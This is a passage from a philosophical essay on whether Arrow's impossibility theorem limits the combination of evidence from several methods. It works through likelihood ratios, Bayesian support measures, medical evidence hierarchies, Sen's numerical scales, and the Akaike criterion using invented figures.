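C's position in the ranking might indicate how far apart A and B are. If a method's three likelihoods were picked at random between 0 and 1, the gap between neighbours would average 1/4 and the gap between first and last would average 1/2, which matches the proportion between the Borda count's one point and two points. But the likelihoods of real hypotheses are not picked at random. Suppose one method gives B, C and A likelihoods of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, while another gives A, B and C likelihoods of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.01. The Borda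 count puts B two points ahead of A on the first method and A only one point ahead of B on the second, even though the likelihood ratio is only 1.25 in favour of B on the first and 10 in favour of A on the second.

The number of hypotheses in between also depends on how finely someone divides the question. If a panel splits the droplet hypothesis into two sizes of droplet, the gap between contact and airborne grows by a point in every ranking that places both sizes between them, even without new evidence.

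A method's ranking of C might instead show how far to trust that method. Suppose three of five methods favour the epicyclic model over the heliocentric one, and the same three rank the blue cheese model above both. A sensible panel would suspect that something was wrong with those three and side with the other two. Under independence, however, the panel must rank the epicyclic and heliocentric models just as it would if the same three methods had ranked blue cheese last. This seems a better objection to independence than the loss of transitivity. A defender can reply that the panel should discard faulty methods before it applies any rule. That saves the condition, but only by having the panel weigh part of the evidence when it chooses its methods.

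Comparing two hypotheses at a time does not always destroy transitivity. Suppose the evidence favours A over B by a likelihood ratio of 2, and B over C by a ratio of 3. It then favours A over C by a ratio of 6, because the likelihood of B cancels when the ratios are multiplied. The same is true when each ratio is the product of ratios from several methods. Separate committees could therefore each work out the ratio for one pair, without knowing anything about the remaining hypothesis, and their results would always form a ranking. Cycles arise only when the committees must also work without the ratios, knowing only which hypothesis in their pair each method ranks higher.

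### Three hypotheses and Bayes' theorem

A Bayesian can compare two hypotheses in the same way, using their odds, which are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. The odds of A against B after evidence $e$ are:

$$\frac{p(A \mid e)}{p(B \mid e)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{p(e \mid A)}{p(e \mid B)}$$

Bayes' theorem divides both probabilities on the left by the total probability of the evidence. A third hypothesis, C, contributes to that total and so affects each probability, but the total cancels out of their ratio.

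Suppose A, B and C are the only possible hypotheses, their priors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the likelihoods of A and B are 0.5 and 0.4. Prior times likelihood is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B, so B ends up four times as probable as A, whatever the likelihood of C. If C's likelihood is 0, the new probabilities of A and B are 0.2 and 0.8. If it is 1, they are about 0.08 and 0.31.

Likelihoodists, who think statisticians should assess evidence only by ratios of objective likelihoods, leave out the priors too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, such a ratio is a pure and objective measure of how strongly the evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Here it is 1.25 in favour of A, again whatever the likelihood of C. (B remains more probable than A only because it started so far ahead.)

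One popular Bayesian measure of support does depend on C. It appears in Stegenga's list of the most plausible measures, and Glass and McCartney have defended it. The measure is the likelihood of a hypothesis divided by the likelihood of its negation:

$$\frac{p(e \mid H)}{p(e \mid \neg H)}$$

The negation of A is "B or C", so its likelihood is the average of B's likelihood and C's, weighted by their priors. The negation of B is "A or C". In the example:

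$$p(e \mid \neg A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times p(e \mid C)}{0.9} \qquad p(e \mid \neg B) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times p(e \mid C)}{0.5}$$

The table gives the scores of A and B on this measure and two others from Stegenga's list, first with C's likelihood set to 0 and then to 1.

| Measure of support | A, if C's likelihood is 0 | B, if C's likelihood is 0 | A, if C's likelihood is 1 | B, if C's likelihood is 1 |
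|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p(e \mid H) / p(e \mid \neg H)$ | 2.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| $p(H \mid e) - p(H)$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| $p(H \mid e) / p(H)$ | 2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

If C's likelihood is 0, B scores higher than A on the popular measure, by 4 to 2.25. If C's likelihood is 1, A scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.44, although the priors and likelihoods of A and B haven't changed. The order switches when C's likelihood passes 0.175. C affects B's score more because it makes up four fifths of the prior probability of B's rivals, but only four ninths of that of A's.

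The difference measure, the Bayesian method given earlier for ranking hypotheses, also reverses its ranking of A and B. The measure in the last row does not, because it equals the likelihood of the hypothesis divided by the total probability of the evidence. That total is the same for A and B, so the measure always ranks them by likelihood.

These reversals occur within a single method's ranking, before any rule combines rankings, so they do not violate Arrow's independence condition. They do cast doubt on the idea that made the condition attractive, that a third hypothesis could never affect the order of two others. But the scores of 2.25 and 4 compare A and B each with all its rivals, including C, rather than directly with each other. Someone choosing between A and B can use their odds, which C cannot change. Measuring how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis against all its rivals,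 however, requires taking C into account, so the resulting ranking should not have to be independent of C.

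## When all methods agree, and when one method decides

Unanimity seems easier to defend than independence. If every method ranks one hypothesis above another, an overall ranking that reverses them seems hard to justify. Stegenga illustrates this with three hypotheses, that the global climate is warming, that it is cooling, and that it is doing neither. The methods measure the Atlantic's temperature, the mass of Arctic ice and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If all three methods ranked warming first and cooling last, a rule that put cooling above warming would seem defective.

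Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods support it, and many of them defend robustness as a useful guide. Stegenga points out that methods can agree on a hypothesis that later turns out to be false. This is compatible with unanimity, because the condition is about which hypothesis the evidence supports, and evidence can support a false hypothesis. A counterexample would need methods that each support one hypothesis while their combined evidence supports its rival.

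### Two doctors and two drugs

Stegenga offers such a case. A hospital's chief of medicine wants to know whether a patient will live longer than a week. Dr Blue reports that she is giving the patient drug X, and Dr Green reports that he is giving the patient drug Y. Each drug on its own helps such patients, so either report alone favours survival. But the chief knows that X and Y together cause lethal kidney damage, so the two reports together favour death.

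Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the hospital has records of 200 similar patients, half of whom survived the week.

| Drugs taken | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 20 | 50 |
| X only | 40 | 0 |
| Y only | 40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 |

Let $H_1$ be survival and $H_2$ death, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the reports that the patient is taking X and Y. Suppose 60 of the 100 survivors took X, as did 50 of the 100 who died. Then $e_1$ has probability 0.6 under $H_1$ and 0.5 under $H_2$, and the figures for $e_2$ are the same. Each report favours survival by a likelihood ratio of 1.2. But only 20 survivors took both drugs, while 50 of those who died did. The two reports together therefore have probability 0.2 under $H_1$ and 0.5 under $H_2$, which favours death by 2.5 to 1. A patient who starts with a 50% chance of survival has a 55% chance after either report alone,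 and a 29% chance after both.

This could not happen if the reports were independent given each hypothesis. That would mean that, among the survivors, patients on X were neither more nor less likely than the others to be on Y, and that the same was true among those who died. The likelihoods of the two reports would then multiply, and so would the likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{p(e_1 \,\&\, e_2 \mid H_1)}{p(e_1 \,\&\, e_2 \mid H_2)} = \frac{p(e_1 \mid H_1)}{p(e_1 \mid H_2)} \times \frac{p(e_2 \mid H_1)}{p(e_2 \mid H_2)}$$

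The product of two ratios above 1 is also above 1. Here it would be 1.44, in favour of survival. The same reasoning works for any number of methods and any pair of hypotheses, so unanimity holds if the methods rank hypotheses by likelihood and are independent given each hypothesis.

If the methods are dependent, the last ratio has to take the first report into account:

$$\frac{p(e_2 \mid H_1 \,\&\, e_1)}{p(e_2 \mid H_2 \,\&\, e_1)}$$

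Of the 60 patients who took X and survived, 20 also took Y. All 50 who took X and died also took Y. The ratio of these two proportions is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by 1.2 gives 0.4, which is the same 2.5 to 1 in favour of death.

Dependence does not always cause a reversal. If Dr Green had merely repeated Dr Blue's report, the second ratio would be 1 and the evidence would still favour survival by 1.2. A reversal also doesn't require a harmful interaction. If the two reports were independent among survivors (joint probability 0.36) but always occurred together among patients who died (0.5), the pair would again favour death. With individual likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5, the joint likelihood can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 under $H_1$ and from 0 to 0.5 under $H_2$, so the individual likelihoods don't determine which hypothesis the pair supports.

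Methods are probably rarely fully independent of each other. The mathematical models of influenza use figures from other methods, sea temperature and ice loss are linked because warmer seas melt ice, and two tests of an AI system may share a flaw.

Even when methods are independent, a ranking they all share is guaranteed to survive combining their results only on some measures of support. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible hypotheses, with priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and each of four independent methods produces a result with likelihoods of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.25 under A, B and C respectively. Any one of these results raises the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.15 and that of B from 0.50 to 0.60. The difference measure ranks hypotheses by how much their probability rises, so on each method's result B ranks above A. All four results together raise A to about 0.32 and B to about 0.65, a gain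 of 0.22 for A and 0.15 for B, so A now ranks above B. Stegenga states the doctors' case using the difference measure, but when there are only two possible hypotheses, that measure always gives the same order as likelihood.

### Does the case refute unanimity?

Stegenga suggests in a footnote that the doctors' case may not violate unanimity after all, because the chief presumably learned about the interaction from a third method. But knowing that X and Y are lethal together gives no reason to expect this patient to die without also knowing that the patient is taking both. On its own, the third method would therefore rank survival and death equally. That tie is still enough to make unanimity inapplicable, since the condition covers only pairs that every method ranks strictly in the same order.

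This defence seems too easy. Every likelihood depends on background knowledge, and if each piece of it counted as another method, the methods would rarely all agree and the condition would rarely apply.

A better defence is that a rule using only rankings could not do better by giving up unanimity. A second patient might take two drugs that each help and do not interact. Both doctors' reports would again rank survival above death, so the rule must return the same verdict for both patients. If it ranks survival first, it is wrong about the first patient, and if it ranks death first, it is wrong about the second. The chief can get both right only by using the joint probability of the reports, which is not in the rankings. The doctors' case is therefore a reason to want more than rankings, but unanimity remains a sensible condition for rules that use only rankings.

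### Total evidence and unequal weights

Stegenga allows exceptions to unanimity but calls non-dictatorship a necessary feature of a combination rule. He derives it from the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. The principle requires anyone estimating a probability to consider all the available evidence. People who ignore some of it may miss the part that would have changed their minds. Stegenga adds that a combination rule would be unnecessary if nobody wanted to consider all or most of the evidence.

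This argument works against a rule that copies one method's ranking and ignores the rest, but not against a serial dictatorship, in which a panel consults its methods in a fixed order and uses the later ones only to break ties. The panel considers all the evidence, but the first method is still a dictator in Arrow's sense. To exclude this rule, Stegenga needs the further premise that the other methods should sometimes outweigh the first.

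When one method decides, the other methods combined should usually be able to outweigh it. Suppose the first method decides, and it favours A over B by a likelihood ratio of 1.1, while three other methods each favour B by a ratio of 10. If the methods are independent given each hypothesis, the combined evidence favours B by about 900 to 1, but the panel must still rank A first.

Giving one method strict priority sometimes loses nothing, however. Suppose the first method's ratio is at least 100 whenever it does not tie two hypotheses, and there are only two other methods, whose ratios never exceed 5. Together, the other two can reach at most 25, so multiplying the ratios always gives the same winner as the first method, unless the first method ties them. Whether a dictator is objectionable therefore depends on how decisive the methods are, and non-dictatorship is not quite the requirement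 of rationality that Stegenga takes it to be.

The condition is also much weaker than requiring equal weights. Suppose five methods vote on two hypotheses, and the first has three votes while the others have one each. The first method is not a dictator, because it loses if all four others oppose it. With five votes, it would always win and so would be a dictator. Lehtinen notes that neither Arrow's framework nor Stegenga's requires equal weights, although the rules people actually use on rankings, such as majority rule and the Borda count, give every method the same weight.

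A heavily weighted method can be overruled when methods give scores instead of votes. In one of Lehtinen's examples, a very reliable method has a weight of 1 and two unreliable methods have weights of 0.1 each. If the methods voted with these weights, the reliable one would be a dictator. But Lehtinen multiplies each method's scores by its weight and adds them up. Suppose the reliable method scores A at 0.1 and B at 0, while both unreliable methods score A at 0 and B at 1. B then wins by 0.2 to 0.1, because the unreliable methods score A and B much further apart than the reliable method does.

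### Randomised trials first

Medicine has a practice that looks like a dictatorship. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment decisions on a systematic assessment of research, often use evidence hierarchies, which rank methods by the strength of the evidence they typically provide. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, reproduces a 2011 example from Oxford. Systematic reviews of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments at random, are at the top. Individual randomised trials come next, together with observational studies that find a dramatic effect. Other studies of patients are lower, and reasoning from biological mechanisms is last.

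A hierarchy ranks methods, whereas a combination rule ranks hypotheses. Whether trials become a dictator therefore depends on how people use the hierarchy.

Some people ignore the lower levels of the evidence hierarchy completely. Stegenga's *Down with the Hierarchies* (2013) cites a textbook that advises readers to stop reading any study that was not randomised. Anyone who follows this advice takes the ranking from randomised trials as the overall ranking, including any ties.

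Landes, in *An Evidence-Hierarchical Decision Aid for Ranking in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a slightly less strict "trumping" interpretation. High-level evidence decides whenever it favours one option, however weakly, and lower-level evidence matters only when high-level evidence favours none. Trials still have strict priority, so they are a dictator in Arrow's sense, but other methods can break their ties.

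GRADE, a system that many health organisations use, has four levels of quality and initially rates trials as high and observational studies as low. Assessors can then lower the rating of a flawed trial, or raise that of an impressive observational study by up to two levels. An observational study can end up above a trial, which is impossible under strict priority. But GRADE is not a full combination rule either. Landes complains that it leaves open, for example, whether three studies with a conflict of interest are worth as much as two without one.

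The best case for strict priority comes from ideal trials. Stegenga cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who showed that if the treated and untreated groups are alike in every other cause of recovery, a higher probability of recovery in the treated group logically implies that the treatment causes recovery. No other evidence could outweigh such a result, so making an ideal trial the dictator would be justified.

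Real trials can't guarantee that the groups are alike, and many have further flaws. Stegenga reports a review of 107 trials of one treatment. In 85% of them, it was unclear whether the researchers enrolling patients could have known who would receive the treatment. Giving trials strict priority would let even a poor one override observational studies as good as those that first linked smoking to lung cancer.

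Trials are also often a poor way to detect harm. Stegenga's example is RECORD, a trial that GlaxoSmithKline began after smaller trials suggested that its drug rosiglitazone caused heart disease and death. The participants had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the trial, so the trial revealed little about how the drug would affect less healthy patients. Doctors and regulators discover most serious harms only after a drug is approved, usually from observational reports.

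Landes cites a list of drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew without any high-level evidence, and argues that if they were right to do so, strict priority is wrong. This does not quite follow, because under strict priority lower-level evidence decides when there is no higher-level evidence. The argument works if earlier trials had favoured the drugs over no treatment, which is probably true in many cases because regulators had approved them. Case reports would then have outweighed trials, which cannot happen under strict priority.

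### Should fruitfulness decide between theories?

Weber, in *Experimentation versus Theory Choice*, defends a dictator for the choice between scientific theories. He is responding to Okasha, who treated Kuhn's criteria as Arrow's voters. Weber sees no reason why science should weigh those criteria equally. He argues that fruitfulness ultimately dictates which theory a scientific community adopts. He equates fruitfulness with the capacity to solve problems.

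On Weber's account, individual scientists may prefer theories for many reasons, but journals, funders and tenure committees reward solved problems. Theories that help scientists solve more problems therefore spread, and the others die out even if nobody decides they are false. His example is genetics in the early twentieth century. The biometric school of Karl Pearson and Raphael Weldon had the more sophisticated mathematics, but Thomas Hunt Morgan's group bred thousands of fruit flies and produced so many results that it filled the leading journals and attracted funding and gifted young researchers.

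Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, replies that non-dictatorship requires only that no single criterion fully determines the choice in every context, so the criteria can have unequal weights. He thinks accuracy and simplicity are obviously important, as well as fruitfulness. This answers Weber's point about weights, but not his claim that fruitfulness in fact decides the choice.

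But the evidence for that claim is thin. A criterion is a dictator only if its ranking prevails even when every other criterion ranks the theories the opposite way, and Weber does not show that the other criteria all favoured the biometricians. He also accepts that a school of research may have its own standard of accuracy. If scientists use that standard to judge whether they have solved a problem, then accuracy helps determine which theory counts as fruitful, so fruitfulness does not decide alone.

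Even if Weber is right about how communities choose theories, his argument does not carry over easily to combining evidence. A hospital choosing precautions against influenza needs to know how the virus spreads, and the hypothesis that leads to the most successful experiments may not be the one the existing evidence best supports.

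## How numerical evidence escapes the theorem

Stegenga's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's problem with numbers that measure how much each voter would gain from each option. Some rules can then meet Arrow's conditions, but only if the numbers allow some comparison between voters. Okasha applied Sen's idea to the choice between scientific theories, and the same reasoning works for methods and hypotheses.

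### Scores instead of rankings

Suppose method $i$ gives each hypothesis $H$ a score $u_i(H)$, with higher scores for better-supported hypotheses. The scores might be likelihoods, but for now they can be any numbers. A rule takes one list of scores from each method and returns an overall ranking. Unanimity and non-dictatorship carry over directly, with $u_i(H_1) > u_i(H_2)$ in place of $H_1 \succ_i H_2$. The two parts of Arrow's independence condition become:

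- Ignore other hypotheses: if every method gives $H_1$ the same score in two profiles, and likewise $H_2$, then the rule orders $H_1$ and $H_2$ the same way in both.
- Use only order: if two profiles of scores produce the same rankings, then the rule returns the same verdict for both.

Arrow's theorem depends on both parts of his condition. Sen kept the first part and dropped the second. Okasha describes this as abandoning the letter of the condition while keeping its spirit.

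Stegenga divides the second part again, into a ban on using anything beyond the order of a criterion's scores and a ban on comparing one criterion's scores with another's. He accepts that neither ban is a principle of good reasoning and that it would be irrational to ignore such information where it exists, but he defends the theorem by arguing that such information rarely exists. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, doubts that the second ban makes sense on its own, because nobody can state it as a condition on a rule without first saying what kind of scale the scores are on.

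### Rescalings that must not change the verdict

If converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changed a rule's result, that result would depend on the choice of units. Sen's framework therefore defines a scale by the rescalings that preserve its information, and requires the rule to give the same result after any of them. The table lists the main cases, where every $b$ is positive. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) sets out most of them formally.

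| Scales | Allowed rescalings of method $i$'s scores | Information that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinal scales | Any increasing function, chosen separately for each method | Each method's order |
| Separate interval scales | $a_i + b_i u_i$ | Relative sizes of gaps within one method |
| Interval scales with a shared unit | $a_i + b\,u_i$ | Relative sizes of gaps, within and between methods |
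| One shared interval scale | $a + b\,u_i$ | The same, and which of two methods gives the higher score |
| Separate ratio scales | $b_i u_i$ | Ratios of scores within one method |
| Absolute scale | None | The scores themselves |

If a rule must give the same result under more rescalings of the scores, it can use less of the information in them. Scores from different methods are more comparable if changing one method's scale requires a matching change to the others.

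Stegenga illustrates this with two friends choosing a holiday. France is worth 1 to Alexa and 2 to Beth, while Germany is worth 3 to Alexa and 1 to Beth. If they add their scores, Germany wins by 4 to 3. If Beth then multiplies her scores by 3, France wins by 7 to 6. So adding makes sense only if they know how a unit on Beth's scale compares with a unit on Alexa's. Stegenga objects that letting Beth rescale only as Alexa does is a needless constraint. Okasha replies that comparability specifies which rescalings must leave the rule's result unchanged, and places no constraint on the friends.

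The friends could also multiply their scores instead of adding them. Germany would then win by 3 to 2 before Beth's change and by 9 to 6 after it.

### Why numbers alone are not enough

Suppose each method has its own interval scale, which anyone may stretch and shift without touching the others. A method scores contact at $p$ and droplet at $q$, with $p > q$. Choose any other two numbers $r > s$. Then the rescaling

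$$u \mapsto a + b\,u, \qquad b = \frac{r - s}{p - q}, \qquad a = r - b\,p$$

turns $p$ into $r$ and $q$ into $s$. For example, multiplying by 9.8 and subtracting 1.95 turns scores of 0.30 and 0.20 into 0.99 and 0.01. A narrow lead has become a huge one, but the rule must treat the two as the same evidence. If the method ties the two hypotheses, a shift turns their common score into any other.

If each method orders contact and droplet the same way in two profiles, we can rescale each method's scores in the first profile until those for contact and droplet match the second. These rescalings are allowed, so they cannot change the verdict on the first profile. A rule that orders the pair using only their scores must then give the same order in both profiles. The combined order of contact and droplet therefore depends only on how each method orders them. This is Arrow's original independence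 condition, and with the other conditions it makes one method a dictator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sen with this finding. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, it holds because a meaningful comparison of gaps takes at least three measurements. An interval scale can record that the gap between contact and droplet is twice the gap between droplet and airborne. But a rule that must ignore airborne when it compares contact with droplet has only two scores from each method, which give one gap and no other gap to compare it with.

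### Adding up the scores in a cycle

Lehtinen shows what a panel gains if it can compare the scores. His three methods form a majority cycle.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

If the methods are equally reliable, the panel can add the scores, and B wins with a total of 1.9. B is only just behind A on the first method and far ahead on the second, but the rankings do not show the size of these gaps.

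Stegenga borrowed from voting theory the argument that counting the strength of preferences rewards fanatics at the expense of moderates. Lehtinen replies that, for methods, "fanaticism" can only mean how reliable a method is and how strong its results are, and that a scientist ought to take both into account. This seems right, because a voter may exaggerate to get more influence, but an experiment has no such motive.

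In the last column, the panel has learned that method 3 is extremely reliable and the others are not, so it gives the methods weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. C now wins easily. (Lehtinen prints 0.1 for B instead of 0.19, apparently leaving out the 0.09 from method 1, but the order is the same.) With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, A would beat B by 1.01 to 1.00. Any of the three hypotheses can therefore come first, depending on the weights.

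Multiplying a method's scores by a weight stretches its scale, so whoever chooses the weights supplies the comparability that separate scales lack. Lehtinen argues that a panel always has some comparability, because by including a method it has already judged that the method deserves more than zero weight. But that judgement alone does not avoid the theorem, because the derivation above already assumes that every $b_i$ is positive. Lehtinen advises a panel with no information about the weights not to combine the evidence.

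A panel might instead try to make the scales comparable by stretching each method's scores until the best hypothesis has 1 and the worst has 0. The scores in the table already have this form. Stretching one method's scores separately then no longer changes the sums, because the panel stretches them back. But the verdict on two hypotheses now depends on the third. If the panel drops C and stretches the scores again, each method gives 1 to whichever of A and B it scored higher and 0 to the other. A wins by two to one, although B beat A by 1.9 to 1.1 when C was on the list. With two hypotheses this procedure is majority rule, so whenever the majorities form a cycle, the verdict on at least one pair must change when the third hypothesis is dropped.

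### Ratios survive separate rescaling

On separate ratio scales, the ratio between two of a method's scores survives every allowed rescaling. A rule can use these ratios by multiplying each hypothesis's scores together:

$$H_1 \succeq H_2 \iff \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(H_1) \ \ge\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(H_2)$$

Multiplying each method $i$'s scores by a positive constant $b_i$ multiplies every hypothesis's product by the same factor, $b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n$, so the ranking does not change.

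The rule meets the remaining conditions as long as no score is negative. It always returns a ranking, because it orders hypotheses by a single number. If every method scores $H_1$ above $H_2$, then $H_1$ has the larger product. The order of two hypotheses depends only on their own scores. No method is a dictator, because if one method favours $H_1$ by a factor of 2, another favours $H_2$ by a factor of 3, and the others are tied, the rule ranks $H_2$ higher. With negative scores, the rule can reverse a unanimous ranking. If two methods each give $H_1$ a score of −2 and $H_2$ a score of 1, both favour $H_2$, but the rule ranks $H_1$ higher because its product is 4 and that of $H_2$ is 1.

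Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found all the rules of this kind that are continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the scores cannot make the verdict jump. When no score is negative, each such rule is a weighted product,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(H)^{w_i}$$

in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive. A rule with two or more positive weights has no dictator. If negative scores are possible, every continuous rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship.

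Zero scores cause a smaller problem. Some economists prefer a stronger version of unanimity, under which $H_1$ must beat $H_2$ if at least one method favours it and none favours $H_2$. Suppose one method scores both hypotheses at 0 and another scores $H_1$ higher. Both products are 0, so the hypotheses tie. According to *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, no continuous rule meets the stronger condition when zeros are possible, but products that give every method positive weight do when all scores are positive. For evidence, the tie seems acceptable. A likelihood of 0 means the evidence could not have occurred if the hypothesis were true, so the panel can discard both hypotheses.

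This result also answers Stegenga's claim that two criteria can be compared only if they share a scale. Okasha points out that separate ratio scales already allow some comparison, because percentages do not depend on the units. For example, one theory can have 10% less scope than another but be 15% more accurate, even if scope and accuracy share no scale.

### Likelihoods as scores

Likelihoods fit this case well. They are never negative, and usually only a constant factor in them depends on an arbitrary choice. Suppose researchers expose ten ferrets to influenza and seven become infected. One hypothesis gives each ferret an independent 70% chance of infection, and another gives it 40%. If the researchers report which seven ferrets fell ill, the likelihoods are about 0.0022 and 0.00035. If they report only the number, the likelihoods are about 0.267 and 0.042, which is 120 times as large,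 because there are 120 ways to choose seven ferrets from ten. The likelihood ratio is 6.3 in both cases, so a panel that multiplies likelihoods need not decide which description of the experiment is right.

The next table adds invented likelihoods to the earlier influenza cycle. It assumes the methods are independent given each hypothesis. Otherwise, the panel would need their joint likelihood.

| | Outbreak patterns | Animal experiments | Mathematical models | Product |
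|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0120 |
| Droplet | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| Airborne | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0075 |

Droplet comes first, contact second and airborne last. Suppose the models' likelihoods were instead 0.10 for contact, 0.05 for droplet and 0.50 for airborne. Their ranking would still be airborne first, contact second and droplet last, so no ranking in the profile would change. But the products would be 0.0030 for contact, 0.0040 for droplet and 0.0075 for airborne, so airborne would come first. The rule avoids the theorem because it can produce different results from the same rankings.

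Okasha worries that an escape like this has a cost. Once the input is rich enough, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, and Kuhn's complaint that there is no single correct rule returns. For likelihoods, however, one further condition settles the matter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and turns a constant factor into a shift:

$$\log\big(b_i\,u_i(H)\big) = \log b_i + \log u_i(H)$$

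So log-likelihoods are on interval scales with a shared unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted a result of John Milnor's to prove that, on such scales, adding the scores is the only rule that compares any two hypotheses without regard to the others, respects the stronger version of unanimity and treats all voters alike.

The proof is easy to see with two methods. Suppose A's scores are 5 and 1, and B's are 2 and 4, so both sum to 6. Shift the first method's scores down by 2 and the second's down by 1. A now has 3 and 0, and B has 0 and 3. Each hypothesis has the other's scores with the methods swapped, so a rule that treats the methods alike must declare a tie. Hypotheses with equal sums therefore always tie. A hypothesis with a higher sum must win, because it scores higher on every method than some hypothesis with the lower sum.

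Methods can be treated alike even when some are more reliable than others, because a correct likelihood already takes reliability into account. A test that gives the right answer 99% of the time, whichever of two hypotheses is true, favours the one it points to by 99 to 1. A test that is right 51% of the time favours it by only 1.04 to 1. Giving the better test extra weight would count its reliability twice. Lehtinen's weights are useful when the scores are not likelihoods, or when the likelihoods don't account for the method's errors.

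### Prior times likelihood

Okasha's main example is the Bayesian way of choosing between theories, which ranks them by the product of prior and likelihood. He treats these two quantities as the voters. A theory with both a higher prior and a higher likelihood than its rival has a higher product, so the rule satisfies unanimity. How it ranks two theories doesn't depend on any others, because each product uses only that theory's own prior and likelihood.

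Neither the prior nor the likelihood is a dictator. If A and B have priors of 0.6 and 0.3 and likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.3, the products are 0.12 and 0.09, and A wins despite its lower likelihood. If the priors stay the same but the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.06 and 0.15, and B wins despite its lower prior. A has the higher prior and B the higher likelihood in both cases, yet the winner changes, so the rule also depends on the sizes of the numbers and not just their order.

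The rule does not satisfy unrestricted domain in Sen's sense, because priors and likelihoods lie between 0 and 1 and the priors of rival theories cannot sum to more than 1. Okasha argues in an appendix that these limits do not explain how the rule escapes the theorem, by showing that no rule restricted to order could meet the other conditions even within the limits. He first notes that an increasing function can map any scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. A rule that used only order and worked in that range would therefore work for all scores, which Arrow's theorem rules out. He then divides one voter's scores by their total, so that they sum to 1 like priors.

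The second step has a gap. When only C's score changes, dividing by the total also changes the scores of A and B, so Okasha has to show that the resulting rule still ignores other theories. He does this by choosing priors that give A and B prescribed values but place the other theories anywhere in the ranking. With exactly three theories, such priors may not exist. For example, if A has a prior of 0.5 and B has 0.3, then C must have 0.2 and cannot rank above either.

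In that case the claim is false. A counterexample is the rule that ranks the theories by their priors if A alone has the highest prior, and by their likelihoods otherwise. This rule uses only order, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also ignores other theories in the required sense, because any two of the priors fix the third. The claim holds if there are four or more theories, or if some probability is reserved for a catch-all that nobody ranks. Okasha's own example has five theories, so he is still right that the Bayesian rule escapes the theorem there because it uses more than order.

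Stegenga objects that Kuhn's criteria have disappeared from this example. If simplicity and scope are supposed to determine the priors, then someone needs a rule for turning them into priors, and that rule faces Arrow's theorem again. Okasha answers that he was not defending Kuhn's list, only showing that conflicting criteria do not always lead to impossibility. The objection has less force for several methods of gathering evidence. The Bayesian rule then ranks hypotheses by

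$$p(H) \times p(e_1 \mid H) \times \cdots \times p(e_n \mid H)$$

if the methods are independent given each hypothesis. The prior enters like the score of one more method. A panel that cannot agree on priors can leave them out and still have a rule that combines the methods.

### Trading fit against simplicity

Okasha's second example comes from statistics. Someone who fits a curve to noisy data can nearly always improve the fit by using a more complicated curve, but part of the improvement comes from fitting the noise. The Akaike criterion therefore subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve in each family. The penalty is $k$, the number of quantities that the family leaves open for the data to settle:

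$$\text{score} = \log(\text{likelihood}) - k$$

A straight line, $y = a + bx$, has two such quantities, and a parabola, $y = a + bx + cx^2$, has three. The exponential curve $y = a^x$ has one. With invented log-likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

| Family | Log-likelihood | $k$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −14.0 | 1 | −15.0 |
| Straight line | −10.0 | 2 | −12.0 |
| Parabola | −9.2 | 3 | −12.2 |

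Fit and simplicity rank the three families in opposite orders, and the straight line wins narrowly. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −8, the parabola would win with a score of −11, though fit and simplicity would still rank the families as before. Okasha checks the conditions as he did for the Bayesian rule. The criterion respects unanimity, ignores other families when comparing two, and has no dictator. It can meet these conditions together because it uses numerical values as well as rankings.

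He adds that both quantities are on an absolute scale, but the rule needs less than that. Adding a constant to every log-likelihood changes nothing, but multiplying them all by a constant can change the result. A statistician who used logarithms to base 2 without adjusting the penalty would multiply them by about 1.44, and the parabola would then beat the straight line, scoring −16.3 against −16.4. The criterion trades fit against simplicity at a fixed rate, with one unit of natural log-likelihood offsetting one extra parameter. Okasha notes that statisticians have sophisticated arguments for this particular rule. Without such an argument, the two scales would be separate and the trade-off arbitrary.

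### When only some methods have likelihoods

Different methods may also provide different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024) raise this problem for concepts with several dimensions, since one dimension may allow only an ordering while another has a ratio scale. Lehtinen doubts that Sen's approach helps in such cases, because it assumes the same kind of scale for everyone. He thinks the only mechanical way to handle them is to reduce everything to rankings, which wastes information. Okasha mentions two papers, from 1996 and 2000, that study voters with different kinds of scale, and suggests that their results might apply to science.

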